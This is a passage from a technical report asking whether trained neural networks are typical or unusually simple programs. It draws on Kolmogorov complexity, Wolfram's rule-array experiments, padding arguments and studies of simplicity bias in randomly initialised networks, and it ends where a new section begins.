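# Are trained neural networks typical programs or unusually simple ones?

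## What it means to call a trained network typical or simple

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear rule. A small network has a few thousand weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Once the weights are set, the network computes a fixed function from inputs (images, sentences, strings of bits) to outputs (a label, the next word, a yes or a no). Training is a search for weights with low loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples.

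Many networks have more weights than training examples, and training could end at any of countless settings of the weights that fit every example but give different outputs on other inputs. Some of those settings are useless on new inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, recall an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave random labels to the pictures in a standard image collection. The networks did not take much longer to fit the random labels than the true ones. A network that has fitted random labels does no better than chance on new pictures, so the ability to fit cannot explain why networks trained on true labels do so well on them. The explanation must lie in which of the fitting settings training tends to reach.

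One answer is that training finds unusually simple functions, and that the regularities people want networks to capture are also simple. Another is that most parameter settings that fit the data are good ones, and training finds a typical one. Whether these answers conflict depends on what "simple" and "typical" mean, and each word has several meanings.

### Function, program and behaviour

A network's program is its weights together with the computation they carry out. Its function is the map from inputs to outputs, whatever weights produce it. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule that takes each weight setting to its function the parameter-function map. The most important feature of this map is that it sends many settings to the same function. One network they studied takes seven yes-or-no inputs, has two hidden layers of 40 units and gives a single yes-or-no output. Counting the constant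 that each unit adds to its sum, it has 2,001 weights. At 32 bits each, these weights have 2^64,032 possible settings, but there are only 2^128 functions from seven bits to one. For example, if the constant at the output unit is large enough to outweigh everything that arrives there, the network outputs yes for every input, and the other 2,000 weights can take any values within limits.

This always-yes network shows why we should ask separately whether the function is simple, whether the program is short and whether the behaviour is predictable. Its function is extremely simple, and anyone can predict its output. But if the 2,000 idle numbers came from coin flips, the program as it stands can't be written down in much less space than it already takes. A short program always computes a simple function, because the program is itself a short description of that function, but a long and messy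 program can also compute a simple function.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard way to make "simple" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other when given a suitable interpreter. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the usual examples. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K. The first million binary digits of π look random but also have a tiny K, because a fixed program can print them when given the number one million, which takes about 30 bits to specify. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program can produce it in less space than quoting it takes. For a function, K is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

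Program length depends on which universal computer is fixed. For example, measuring it in LISP gives different numbers from measuring it in Java. By the invariance theorem, the two measures differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, because adding a Java-to-LISP translator turns any Java program into a LISP program. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, compare the choice of computer to the choice of zero on a thermometer.

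The constant is as long as a translator between the two languages, so if two functions differ in complexity by less than that, changing the language can reverse their order. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that any preference among objects amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, since one can always design a code that gives the preferred objects the shortest codewords. A claim that trained networks are simple therefore needs either a named language or differences in length larger than the length of the translator. No program can compute K for every object, so researchers can only bound it from above by giving a short description, or use computable stand-ins such as the output size of a file compressor.

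K also yields a way to weight hypotheses before seeing any data, called the universal prior. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter than a rival's starts with 1,024 times the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous (Sterkenburg, *Solomonoff Induction*, 2026). The prior is attractive because it gives every object at least as much probability as any computable distribution does, up to a constant factor that depends on the distribution and not on the object. However, it is not computable. Sterkenburg gives a short argument, after the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one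 half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Sterkenburg also doubts that the universal prior provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The strongest version of the claim that trained networks are simple is that training favours functions roughly as the universal prior would.

### Short programs with unpredictable behaviour

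K measures a program's length but not its running time, so a short program isn't necessarily easy to predict. Elementary cellular automata are the standard examples. Each is a row of black and white cells, and at each step a rule sets every cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight colour patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Zwirn and Delahaye start each rule from a single black cell. Running a rule to row n generally takes on the order of n² cell updates. Under rule 158, however, every row repeats one of two short patterns, depending on whether n is odd or even, so one can write row n directly in time proportional to n. They could see no such pattern for rule 30, whose specification is equally short, or for rule 110, which can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row.

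Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a process computationally irreducible when no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Zwirn and Delahaye propose a precise definition, under which a process is irreducible if any program that computes its nth state for every n must produce, along the way, data from which the earlier states can be computed with little extra work. They don't require the program to pass through exactly the same states as the process, because a program could carry slightly altered states and correct them at the end. They prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no program can compute its nth state faster than simulating it.

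Irreducibility is a property of a rule over endlessly many cases, since the fastest program for any single outcome just prints the answer. A single pass through a network takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so irreducibility applies to networks only across many inputs, or in long runs where outputs are fed back in as inputs. An irreducible process can still be predictable in some respects. Even for rule 30, we know in advance that the black cells in row n lie within a span of 2n + 1 cells.

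### Typical of which set?

An object is typical only relative to a set. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* defines an exact measure of this, called randomness deficiency. Picking out one member of a set S by its position in a list takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. A member's deficiency is log₂|S| minus its K given S. When the deficiency is near zero, no simple property distinguishes the object from most of the set. For example, a string of 500 zeros followed by 500 coin flips is highly atypical among all 1,000-bit strings, with a deficiency of about 500, but typical among those that begin with 500 zeros.

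For a network there are three sets, or reference classes, that people have in mind, often without saying which:

- all functions from the inputs to the outputs;
- all weight settings of the given architecture;
- all weight settings that fit the training data.

In a count over functions, the always-yes function is one of 2^128. In a count over weight settings, each function counts once for every setting that computes it (or, if the weights are real numbers, in proportion to the volume of those settings), and a great many settings may compute always-yes. So the same network can be highly unusual under one count and typical under the other.

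### Any storable network computes an atypically simple function

A counting argument shows that simple functions are rare in the class of all functions. There are fewer than 2^(m−k) programs shorter than m − k bits, and each produces at most one object. So fewer than one in 2^k of the 2^m strings of m bits has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, whatever the programming language.

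A function from n bits to one bit can be written as such a string, its truth table, which lists the function's output for each of the 2^n possible inputs. Almost no function has a description much shorter than its table. Almost all functions also need large Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, and *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) gives the proof in a few lines. Each gate has at most 16 possible operations and a choice of two inputs, so S gates can compute at most about S^S, or 2^(S log₂ S), different functions. There are 2^(2^n) functions in total. If S is noticeably below 2^n/n, the exponent S log₂ S is smaller than 2^n, and circuits with S gates can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are also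 enough for any function, so Shannon's lower bound is close to the best possible.

Real networks are far smaller than this. A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is less than the truth table of a function with 44 yes-or-no inputs. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a typical function of 784 bits needs roughly 10^233 gates. If a trillion-weight network uses each weight once per picture, a circuit that does the same arithmetic needs perhaps a few thousand gates per weight, well under 10^16 altogether. The argument applies from a few dozen inputs upward, but not to very small inputs. A typical function of seven bits needs only about 18 gates, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their 2,001-weight network can express almost all seven-bit functions.

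Neither of the two obvious ways around this result works. The first is to accept a network that only approximates the function. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) repeats Shannon's count for circuits that only correlate with a function, and shows that beating coin-flipping by a margin γ on a typical function still takes on the order of γ²2^n/log(γ²2^n) gates. For a margin of one per cent, this reduces a gate count of more than 200 digits by a factor of only about 10,000.

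Real-valued weights could in principle hold unlimited information in their decimals, but a fully connected network whose units output 0 or 1 can still compute only a limited number of functions. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, define the capacity of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute as its weights range over all real values. If the layers have sizes n₁, n₂, …, n_L, the capacity is at most the sum, over each pair of adjacent layers k and k + 1, of n_k × n_(k+1) × the size of the smallest layer up to and including k. For 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, this bound is about 1.4 billion bits, while a typical function requires about 10^236. Decimals beyond those needed to specify the function have no effect on it.

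It follows that any network small enough to store computes an atypically simple function, provided it has more than a few dozen inputs. This is equally true of a network with random weights. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) similarly remark that no model running on a computer can generate data more complex than its own program. This is also a weak sense of "simple", since a function with a K of ten trillion bits is simple only compared with its truth table. The fact that trained networks compress the truth table enormously is therefore not evidence that training favors simple functions.

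### Among functions that fit, good generalisation is rare

A fairer comparison is with the functions that agree with the training data. These can also be counted, as Ebtekar and colleagues do in a small example. The example uses functions that take each of the 19 numbers from 0 to 18 to one of the same 19 numbers, with three observations showing that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. The values at the other 16 inputs are free, so 19^16 functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19^15 of these send 0 to 0, exactly 19^15 send 0 to 1, and so on through all 19 possible answers. The same even split holds at each of the unseen inputs. Someone who starts with equal belief in every function and updates correctly on the observations therefore learns nothing about where 0 goes, and still gives each answer a probability of 1/19.

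Suppose a function modulo 19 (where only remainders after division by 19 count) sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone guesses that it sends 0 to 0, because the identity function, f(x) = x, fits. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it sends 0 to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues show that dismissing the second fit as less impressive, on the grounds that the function comes from a larger and more flexible family, assumes what it is meant to prove. The identity belongs to the family of straight lines modulo 19, which has 361 members, and the cubic belongs to a family of cubics with fixed leading terms, which also has 361 members. Most people find the second family contrived, but that preference comes from the observer, since the two families are the same size.

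Testing a function on held-out inputs does not help predict its answers on the rest. If one draws functions at random from those that fit until one also passes the test, that function is still equally likely to give any answer on the remaining inputs. Past experience with other problems does not help either, because predicting which function comes next is a learning problem of the same kind, and the same count applies to it. This is a version of a no-free-lunch theorem. In David Wolpert's original, as Goldblum and colleagues restate it, every learning method averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. Their own version uses K. If labels are drawn uniformly at random, then with high probability no classifier with a description much shorter than the list of labels does appreciably better than guessing, even on the labelled data it was given. The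 problems people care about are not uniform draws, and their labels do compress. That explains how learning is possible, but leaves open why neural networks exploit this compressibility.

In the 19-value example, whatever the true function is, a function drawn at random from those that fit the three observations gets, on average, fewer than one of the 16 unseen values right. Only about one in two million gets at least half of them right. With thousands of unseen inputs instead of 16, the share of fitting functions that do well is close to zero. A network that generalises is therefore not typical of the functions that fit its data, so if trained networks are "typical", they must be typical of something else.

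The obvious way to judge whether a trained network is typical is to compare it with the other weight settings that fit its data. Training moves through the space of weights rather than drawing from a list that counts each function once, and some functions may occupy far more of that space than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assume that stochastic gradient descent samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. If that is right, and if functions that generalise fill most of that region, a trained network could be a typical weight setting that computes an unusual function, and both answers to this report's question would be true. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unsettled whether weight space favours short programs in general, and what follows for the optimisers people use in practice.

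## The argument that trained networks are typical programs

The most detailed case for calling trained networks typical is Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). Wolfram argues that training searches among possible programs until it finds one that happens to give the right outputs, rather than building a mechanism. Since even very simple programs often behave in complicated ways, the one it finds is usually complicated too. Wolfram (2025) is the same essay in book form.

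He simplifies neural networks until he can see everything inside them. He starts with an ordinary network of about 100 weights, trained to compute a step-shaped function of one number. The network still works when its weights can take only coarse, discrete values. A sparser version, in which each unit takes input from at most two others, also learns the function. He then removes the numbers entirely.

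### Rule arrays

A rule array is a grid of black and white cells, filled in row by row from a given top row. It works like an elementary cellular automaton, except that each position in the grid has its own rule. These choices of rule correspond to a network's weights. In Wolfram's first example, each position uses either rule 4 or rule 146. Rule 4 makes a cell black only if the cell directly above it was black and that cell's two neighbours were white. Rule 146 makes a cell black if all three were black, or if exactly one was black and it was a neighbour.

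Wolfram uses a very simple training method. He switches the rule at one random position, runs the array, and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. His first target is a pattern that starts from a single black cell, survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. The search finds such patterns easily. Different runs end in different arrays. A few are simple, but most produce intricate patterns that happen to die out after 50 steps.

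One can build a simple solution by hand with a single use of rule 146. If every position follows rule 4, a lone black cell survives unchanged forever. Putting rule 146 directly below it, in the row where the pattern should end, turns that cell white, and nothing else turns black. Wolfram reports that the random search normally doesn't find this solution.

The search isn't biased against the straight track, but that track is just one of a great many solutions. A lone black cell affects only three cells in the next row, and at each of these the two rules give opposite colours. Of the eight ways to assign rules to the three positions, one leaves no black cells, and three leave a lone black cell in the same column or one place to the left or right. There are therefore more than 10^23 one-cell-wide tracks that die on time. Each comes from exactly as many arrays as the straight track does, and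 wider patterns add more solutions.

The second target is the step function. The input is the position of a black cell in the top row, and the output is the position of a black cell in the bottom row. After 50,000 random changes, the arrays almost always compute the function accurately, again in different and complicated ways. Wolfram then ran one trained array on every possible top row, including rows with several black cells, which were not used in training. The most common result was a blank bottom row, and the next two most common were exactly the outputs for 0 and 1. So the array somewhat tended to produce the outputs it was trained to give even on unfamiliar inputs, but he could find no simple description of which inputs led to which output.

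He also compared three ways to make an array compute a given function of three bits: searching exhaustively for the smallest array, evolving one by random changes, and engineering one from a logical formula. The engineered arrays were the largest and the only ones whose workings he could follow. The evolved arrays and the smallest ones both looked random.

### What Wolfram concludes

Wolfram compares a trained system to a dry-stone wall, whose builder picks up stones lying about and fits them together as well as possible, instead of making bricks to a plan. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available. He thinks training similarly assembles pieces of complicated behaviour that already exist among possible programs.

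He concludes that nobody should expect a general explanation of how a trained system works, because one can trace every step without getting an explanation that a person could follow. He also concludes that there is a trade-off between power and predictability. People can work out a system's behaviour in advance only if it is computationally reducible, meaning that some shortcut to its results exists, and he thinks that a system restricted in this way loses most of what makes machine learning succeed.

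However, Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that follow a simple law. The usual comparison is a gas, whose pressure is easy to predict even though nobody can track its molecules. He expects large networks to contain such pockets, and gives the smooth fall in loss during training as an example. But he doubts that the pockets will cover what people want to know.

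### How far the models support the conclusions

These systems are tiny, and their tasks are far from language or vision. Wolfram's reasonable answer is that he got to rule arrays from a real network by small steps, each of which kept the ability to learn. He also trained a fully connected network in which every connection either passes a signal on or flips it, and every unit takes a majority vote. After 1,000 random changes, the pattern of connections still looked random, even where the network had learned its function perfectly.

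The search is a more serious problem. Nothing in it rewards simplicity, and it accepts every change that doesn't make the result worse. If a search of this kind continues after reaching the target, it visits all the solutions within its reach equally often in the long run. Its design therefore nearly guarantees a messy solution if most are messy. Gradient descent doesn't wander at random, although the usual training loss doesn't reward short programs either. The search method also changes the result in Wolfram's own systems. For a target of 30 steps, he started from an array with the same rule everywhere and always made the single most helpful change. This produced a solution he calls very "mechanical". On the step function, the same method got stuck from almost any starting point, so it isn't a general remedy. But the 30-step result shows that the messiness comes partly from the search and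 the starting point, not only from the space of programs.

Wolfram infers irreducibility itself from how complicated the pictures look. He relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other. Irreducibility is hard to establish in particular cases. *Book Review*, an early assessment of his *A New Kind of Science*, describes a small Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that takes exponential time to solve a certain problem. Wolfram showed that no machine with up to four internal states solves the problem more efficiently, but he only conjectured that no machine of any size does substantially better.

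The results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* show that a tangled picture is weak evidence that nothing about a process is predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grained versions of all 256 elementary automata, in which one large cell summarises a block of small ones. Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern when run by itself from a random starting row. But if you group its cells in threes, call a group black only when all three cells are black, and look at every third row, the groups follow rule 128 exactly, under which black regions shrink from both ends. Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, though many of the coarse versions are complicated and they found none for rule 30. To their knowledge, rule 110 was the only elementary automaton proven irreducible, and even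 that has a coarse version with trivial behaviour. Their results concern automata with one rule everywhere, so they don't carry over directly to mixed arrays.

### Exacting targets give simpler behaviour

Wolfram's later experiments qualify the 2024 conclusions. In the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* (2025), he evolves four-colour cellular automata, with the same rule at every position, toward a wider range of targets. One target is three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. A typical successful run took about 4,000 random changes. Its early patterns were complicated, but the final one was almost completely simple.

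This time Wolfram also ran the patterns through a standard file compressor and used their compressed size as a gauge of irregularity. On average, the compressed size rose early in evolution, peaked, and then fell as the automaton approached the target. The final patterns were much more compressible than those of most randomly chosen rules, though usually not as simple as the simplest random ones. He calls this in-between behaviour "mechanoidal" because it contains recognisable bits of mechanism with patches of disorder between them.

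How much disorder remains depends on the target. When he asked only for equal numbers of the four colours in the final row, many solutions achieved this at step 50 by luck, and the numbers were unequal just before and after. When he also required the result to survive small disturbances, the exact solutions became simple. The target of a 50-step lifetime again gave mostly complicated patterns, and he suggests that it isn't strict enough to eliminate the irreducibility. The best-known demonstration of 2024 used this lifetime target, which leaves an unusually large amount of room for disorder.

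A network that must fit millions of examples, many of them slight variations on one another, seems closer to the strict and disturbance-proof targets than to the lifetime one. But the comparison is loose, because these automata start from a blank rule and have only about 126 bits to adjust. They therefore have much less room for clutter than a rule array or a network. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), Wolfram repeated that training almost never produces an understandable mechanism, and that a trained network can therefore always do something unexpected.

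### The padding argument

A counting argument shows that even if training yields a typical program among those that fit the data, the function that program computes need not be complicated.

Suppose the shortest program for a function has k bits, and the computer can tell where a program ends and ignores whatever comes after. Adding any L − k bits to that program doesn't change what it does, so for any L much larger than k, there are 2^(L−k) padded programs of L bits for the same function. At least one in 2^k of all L-bit strings is therefore a program for that function, however large L is. Almost all of the padded programs look random, because most padding can't be compressed much. Fewer than one in a million of them can be compressed below L − k − 20 bits.

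For example, suppose a 500-bit rule generates 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and we draw million-bit programs at random until one reproduces the labels. The rule has 2^999,500 padded copies. A program that stores the labels needs about 10,000 bits for them, so there are at most about 2^990,000 such programs. The copies of the rule outnumber them by a factor of about 2^9,500. Yet if we were given one of these copies as a bare string, we could almost certainly not compress it by more than about 520 of its million bits, and we would have good reason to call it random.

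Balduzzi (2014) states in *Falsifiable implies Learnable* that if one pads all programs to the same length, draws one uniformly and lets the length grow, each t-bit program gets a weight of 2^(−t), which gives Solomonoff's universal prior. Drawing uniformly from only the padded programs that reproduce the observations so far gives the predictions of Solomonoff's method. So in a language with free padding, drawing a typical program that fits the data is the same as favouring short programs that fit the data. Similar reasoning underlies the result, discussed in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), that a universal computer fed random bits produces simple outputs with high probability and complex ones with exponentially low probability.

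Wolfram's lists of small Turing machines show the effect of padding. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* counts 17 machines with two internal states that correctly add one to any number, 8,934 with three states, and more than nine million with four. By the formula in Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), the total numbers of machines are 4,096, about three million and about 4.3 billion. The share that adds one therefore falls only from 0.42 per cent to 0.30 and then to roughly 0.21, while the number of machines grows a millionfold. More than half of the 8,934 three-state machines are two-state machines padded with a third state that they never enter. The two table entries for that state can take any of 144 settings, and the state can go in either of two places in the table, so the 17 two-state machines become 4,896 three-state ones.

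The rule arrays also contain rules that have no effect. In the hand-built solution for 50 steps, only the rules of the three cells below the black one matter in each row. If the grid is 50 rows deep and 101 cells wide, that makes 150 cells out of 5,050. The other 4,900 depend only on white cells and stay white under either rule. Choosing their rules at random would make the array look like noise, but the pattern would still be a straight line.

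The argument has two limits. First, a typical program that fits the data may still make mistakes on new inputs, because adding one exception to a short program makes it only slightly longer. For example, Wolfram found three-state machines that add one correctly to every number from 0 to 14 but turn 15 into 20. Second, the language must allow programs to contain bits that don't affect what they do. *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* argues that a compiled program picked uniformly at random almost surely has no shorter equivalent, since compiled C programs can contain blocks of raw data and each different block can produce different behaviour. This claim is about all programs, not just those that fit some data, but it shows that the share of bits that affect behaviour depends on the language.

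### What padding leaves of Wolfram's case

Wolfram could object that the cells in his tangled pictures are active, and that changing one often ruins the result. This is a fair objection to the simplest form of the padding argument, but active steps can also be wasted. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, he finds that 299 of the 4,096 two-state machines compute the identity function, the simplest function there is, which returns its input unchanged. Two of them can take as many as 8,189 steps on an 11-bit number, all of them active, going through patterns like a binary counter before returning the same number.

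It is also possible to guarantee something about the result of a complicated process. One three-colour automaton in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* turns a block of n coloured cells into 2n of them, after passing through a pattern that looks disordered. Wolfram gives an argument that it always succeeds. The white border of the pattern can only stand still or move inward, so the disorder can't spread, and the rule for the interior keeps the disorder from dying out before the border has removed it. For a similar-looking automaton he has no such argument, only a test up to n = 100,000 that found no failure. The trade-off between power and predictability therefore applies to predicting everything a system will do, but some individual properties can still be easy to predict, and these may include the one that matters.

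So Wolfram is probably right about the program. If training draws a typical setting from those that fit, we should expect weights that look random, differ from run to run and don't resemble anything an engineer would write. It doesn't follow that the function is complicated, or that it has no short description. Nor can we tell a typical program from the shortest one by whether it looks random. The shortest program must look random too, since any regularity in it could be used to shorten it. This agrees with what Wolfram saw in his smallest arrays. How much of his broader conclusion holds for neural networks depends on whether their weights behave like a programming language with plenty of padding, so that simple functions take up a large share of the settings that fit.

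## What networks with random weights compute

Without training a network, researchers can estimate how much of weight space simple functions occupy. They draw all of the network's weights at random, run it on every possible input, record the function it computes, and repeat with new weights. After many draws, how often a function appears estimates its share of weight space, weighted by the distribution from which the weights were drawn. This share is called the function's prior probability, P(f), because it is the chance of getting f before any training data are used. Researchers then compare each function's P(f) with its complexity.

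### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of their network's 2,001 weights and recorded which of the 2^128 functions of seven bits each setting computed. The network's hidden units use the ReLU rule, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in that many draws would be less than one in 10^18. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed.

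When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r). This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text. The 89 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. It makes the probabilities add up to about one and was not fitted to the data. If the law holds all the way down the list, the most and least likely functions differ by a factor of about 10^39, but a sample of ten billion can show a factor of at most 10^10, and the rest is extrapolation. Under the same law, each doubling of the rank adds the same amount of probability. Half of all random networks would then compute one of the top 2^64 functions, which are only one in 18 quintillion of all the functions.

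To measure complexity, they wrote each function's truth table as a string of 128 bits and counted the distinct patterns that Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, uses to build the string. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the function's shortest logical formula and with two measures of how easily its output changes when an input does. The distribution of the weights (bell-shaped or uniform, with various spreads) made little difference. In a larger test, they ran 1,000 photographs through a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded the labels it gave under random weights. The more likely labellings were again simpler.

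### Why frequent functions must be simple

There is a general argument that predicts this pattern. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive an upper limit on the probability of a function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the kind of network but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

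The bound comes from the coding theorem, which Levin proved in 1974 for a universal computer that reads random bits as its program. Under the theorem, the probability of any output x lies between 2^(−K(x)) and a constant multiple of that. The lower limit follows from the padding argument. The upper limit, which is harder to prove, means that every frequent output has a short program.

A form of the upper limit still holds for networks, even though they aren't universal computers. A program can go through every setting of the weights at some finite precision, work out the function each one gives, and count how often each function occurs. It can then assign shorter codewords to more frequent functions, so that a function with probability P gets a codeword of about log₂(1/P) + 1 bits. The program and the codeword together are enough to recover the function, so a function that one setting in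 1,024 computes has a description of about 11 bits plus the length of the program. The program is short, because a few lines of code can describe the layout of a typical network. It would take impractically long to run, but K doesn't depend on running time.

The argument fails if the map is complicated. Dingle and colleagues built a map from 32-bit strings to 32-bit strings out of a random table of 1,024 plus and minus ones. Some outputs were far more frequent than others, but frequency was unrelated to complexity, because any description of the map has to include the whole random table. When they filled the table with copies of one simple row, each shifted one place from the last, the frequent outputs were simple again.

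The theorem can't be applied directly because K is uncomputable, so Dingle and colleagues replace K with a compression measure. They use a and b to account for the difference between the two measures and for the theorem's unknown constant. They estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among them, and they either set b to zero or fit it to a small sample. They treat the resulting formula as an assumption to test, and it did well on systems as different as RNA folding and a model of interest rates. It would fail for a map that mostly produced strings like the digits of π, whose low K a compressor can't detect.

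For networks there is no matching lower limit. A simple output can't be very rare on a universal computer, but a function that is simple to program can be rare in a network whose design has no easy way to express it. Dingle and colleagues found many simple but rare outputs in the maps they studied, though together these outputs have little of the probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs (for a network, unusually regular weights), of which there are few.

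As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the bound implies only that a bias, if there is one, must be toward simple functions. It does not prove that any network has such a bias, since a map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, which systems have this bias is still an open question.

### Random networks ignore small changes

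*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2019) proves that the bias exists for ReLU networks with very wide layers and random weights that sort strings of n bits into two classes. It examines how many bits one must flip to change a network's answer. For any given string, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. If one flips bits in random order, the average number needed grows in proportion to n, and it was about n/3 in simulations with two hidden layers. For strings of 10,000 bits, these formulas give at least 13 well-chosen flips, or about 3,300 random ones. A classifier drawn uniformly from all possible classifiers changes its answer after one well-chosen flip, or after two random ones on average.

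The proof uses the fact that a very wide random network adds up a huge number of independent contributions, so its outputs on different inputs follow a joint bell curve in which the correlation between two outputs depends only on how similar the inputs are. Flipping one of the n input bits moves the output by at most about 2/√n of its typical size. Random flips partly cancel, so h flips move it by about 2√(h/n), and h must reach roughly n/4 before the output is likely to cross zero and change the class. Choosing the best flip at every step takes far fewer flips, because the best of n flips moves the output more than a typical one does and the chosen flips all push it in the same direction. De Palma and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and found that the distance to the nearest change of class grew with n in the same way.

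This kind of simplicity is different from a low K, as the parity function shows. Parity returns yes when the number of ones in a string is even. A one-line program computes it, yet flipping any single bit changes the answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes parity with a probability that shrinks exponentially with n. So parity has a low K, but its probability is far below the upper bound given by Dingle and colleagues.

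Whether parity counts as an exception depends on the language used to measure complexity. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis (Mingard, 2025), studies a network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to logical formulas of a standard form. Each formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", and each condition joins some inputs, or their negations, by "and". Under random weights, functions with short formulas of this kind are exponentially more likely than functions with long ones. Parity has one of the longest formulas. For seven inputs it needs 64 conditions, one for each string with an even number of ones, because any condition that covers two of these strings also covers a string with an odd number. The invariance theorem doesn't make the two measures agree, because it applies only to languages that can express every program, and these formulas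 have no loops or counters.

### Turning the bias down

Random networks could favour simple functions without that bias being the reason trained networks generalise. Testing whether it is the reason requires changing the bias and seeing how learning changes. This is difficult in ReLU networks, because their bias barely depends on how widely the random weights spread. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh, a function that smoothly squeezes each unit's sum into the range from −1 to 1. In deep tanh networks, the bias does depend on the spread of the weights, written σ_w. When σ_w is low, two similar inputs stay similar or become more so as they pass through the layers, which physicists call an ordered regime. When σ_w is high, small differences grow from layer to layer, and the network is chaotic.

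Their main network had ten layers of 40 units and again took seven yes-or-no inputs. With σ_w = 1, its prior resembled that of a ReLU network. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but random networks mostly computed complex functions because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this at σ_w = 1. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), each extra bit of complexity multiplies the total probability at that level by 2^0.2, which comes to a factor of a million over 100 bits.

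Zipf's law, under which probability is proportional to one over rank, also describes this balance. If about 2^K functions are simpler than f, then f has a rank of about 2^K, and one over the rank is about 2^(−K). Mingard's thesis argues that efficient learning requires a prior of this shape, since a flatter one gives too much probability to complex functions and a steeper one makes many targets impossible to learn. Solomonoff's universal prior decays at the same rate, but some researchers object to calling the networks' prior Solomonoff's because a network of fixed size can't run arbitrary programs.

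Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on half of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors on that half, and tested them on the other half. The σ_w = 8 networks did much worse on simple targets. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the σ_w = 1 networks usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as expected from the counting argument.

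They also capped complexity and discarded every function above the cap. Once the cap exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further made little difference to the σ_w = 1 networks, which rarely produced complex functions. The uniform learner's errors grew in proportion to the cap. This is a good answer to the old worry that a model with too much capacity must overfit, because the σ_w = 1 network can express complex functions but rarely does.

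### Predicting the result of training from the prior

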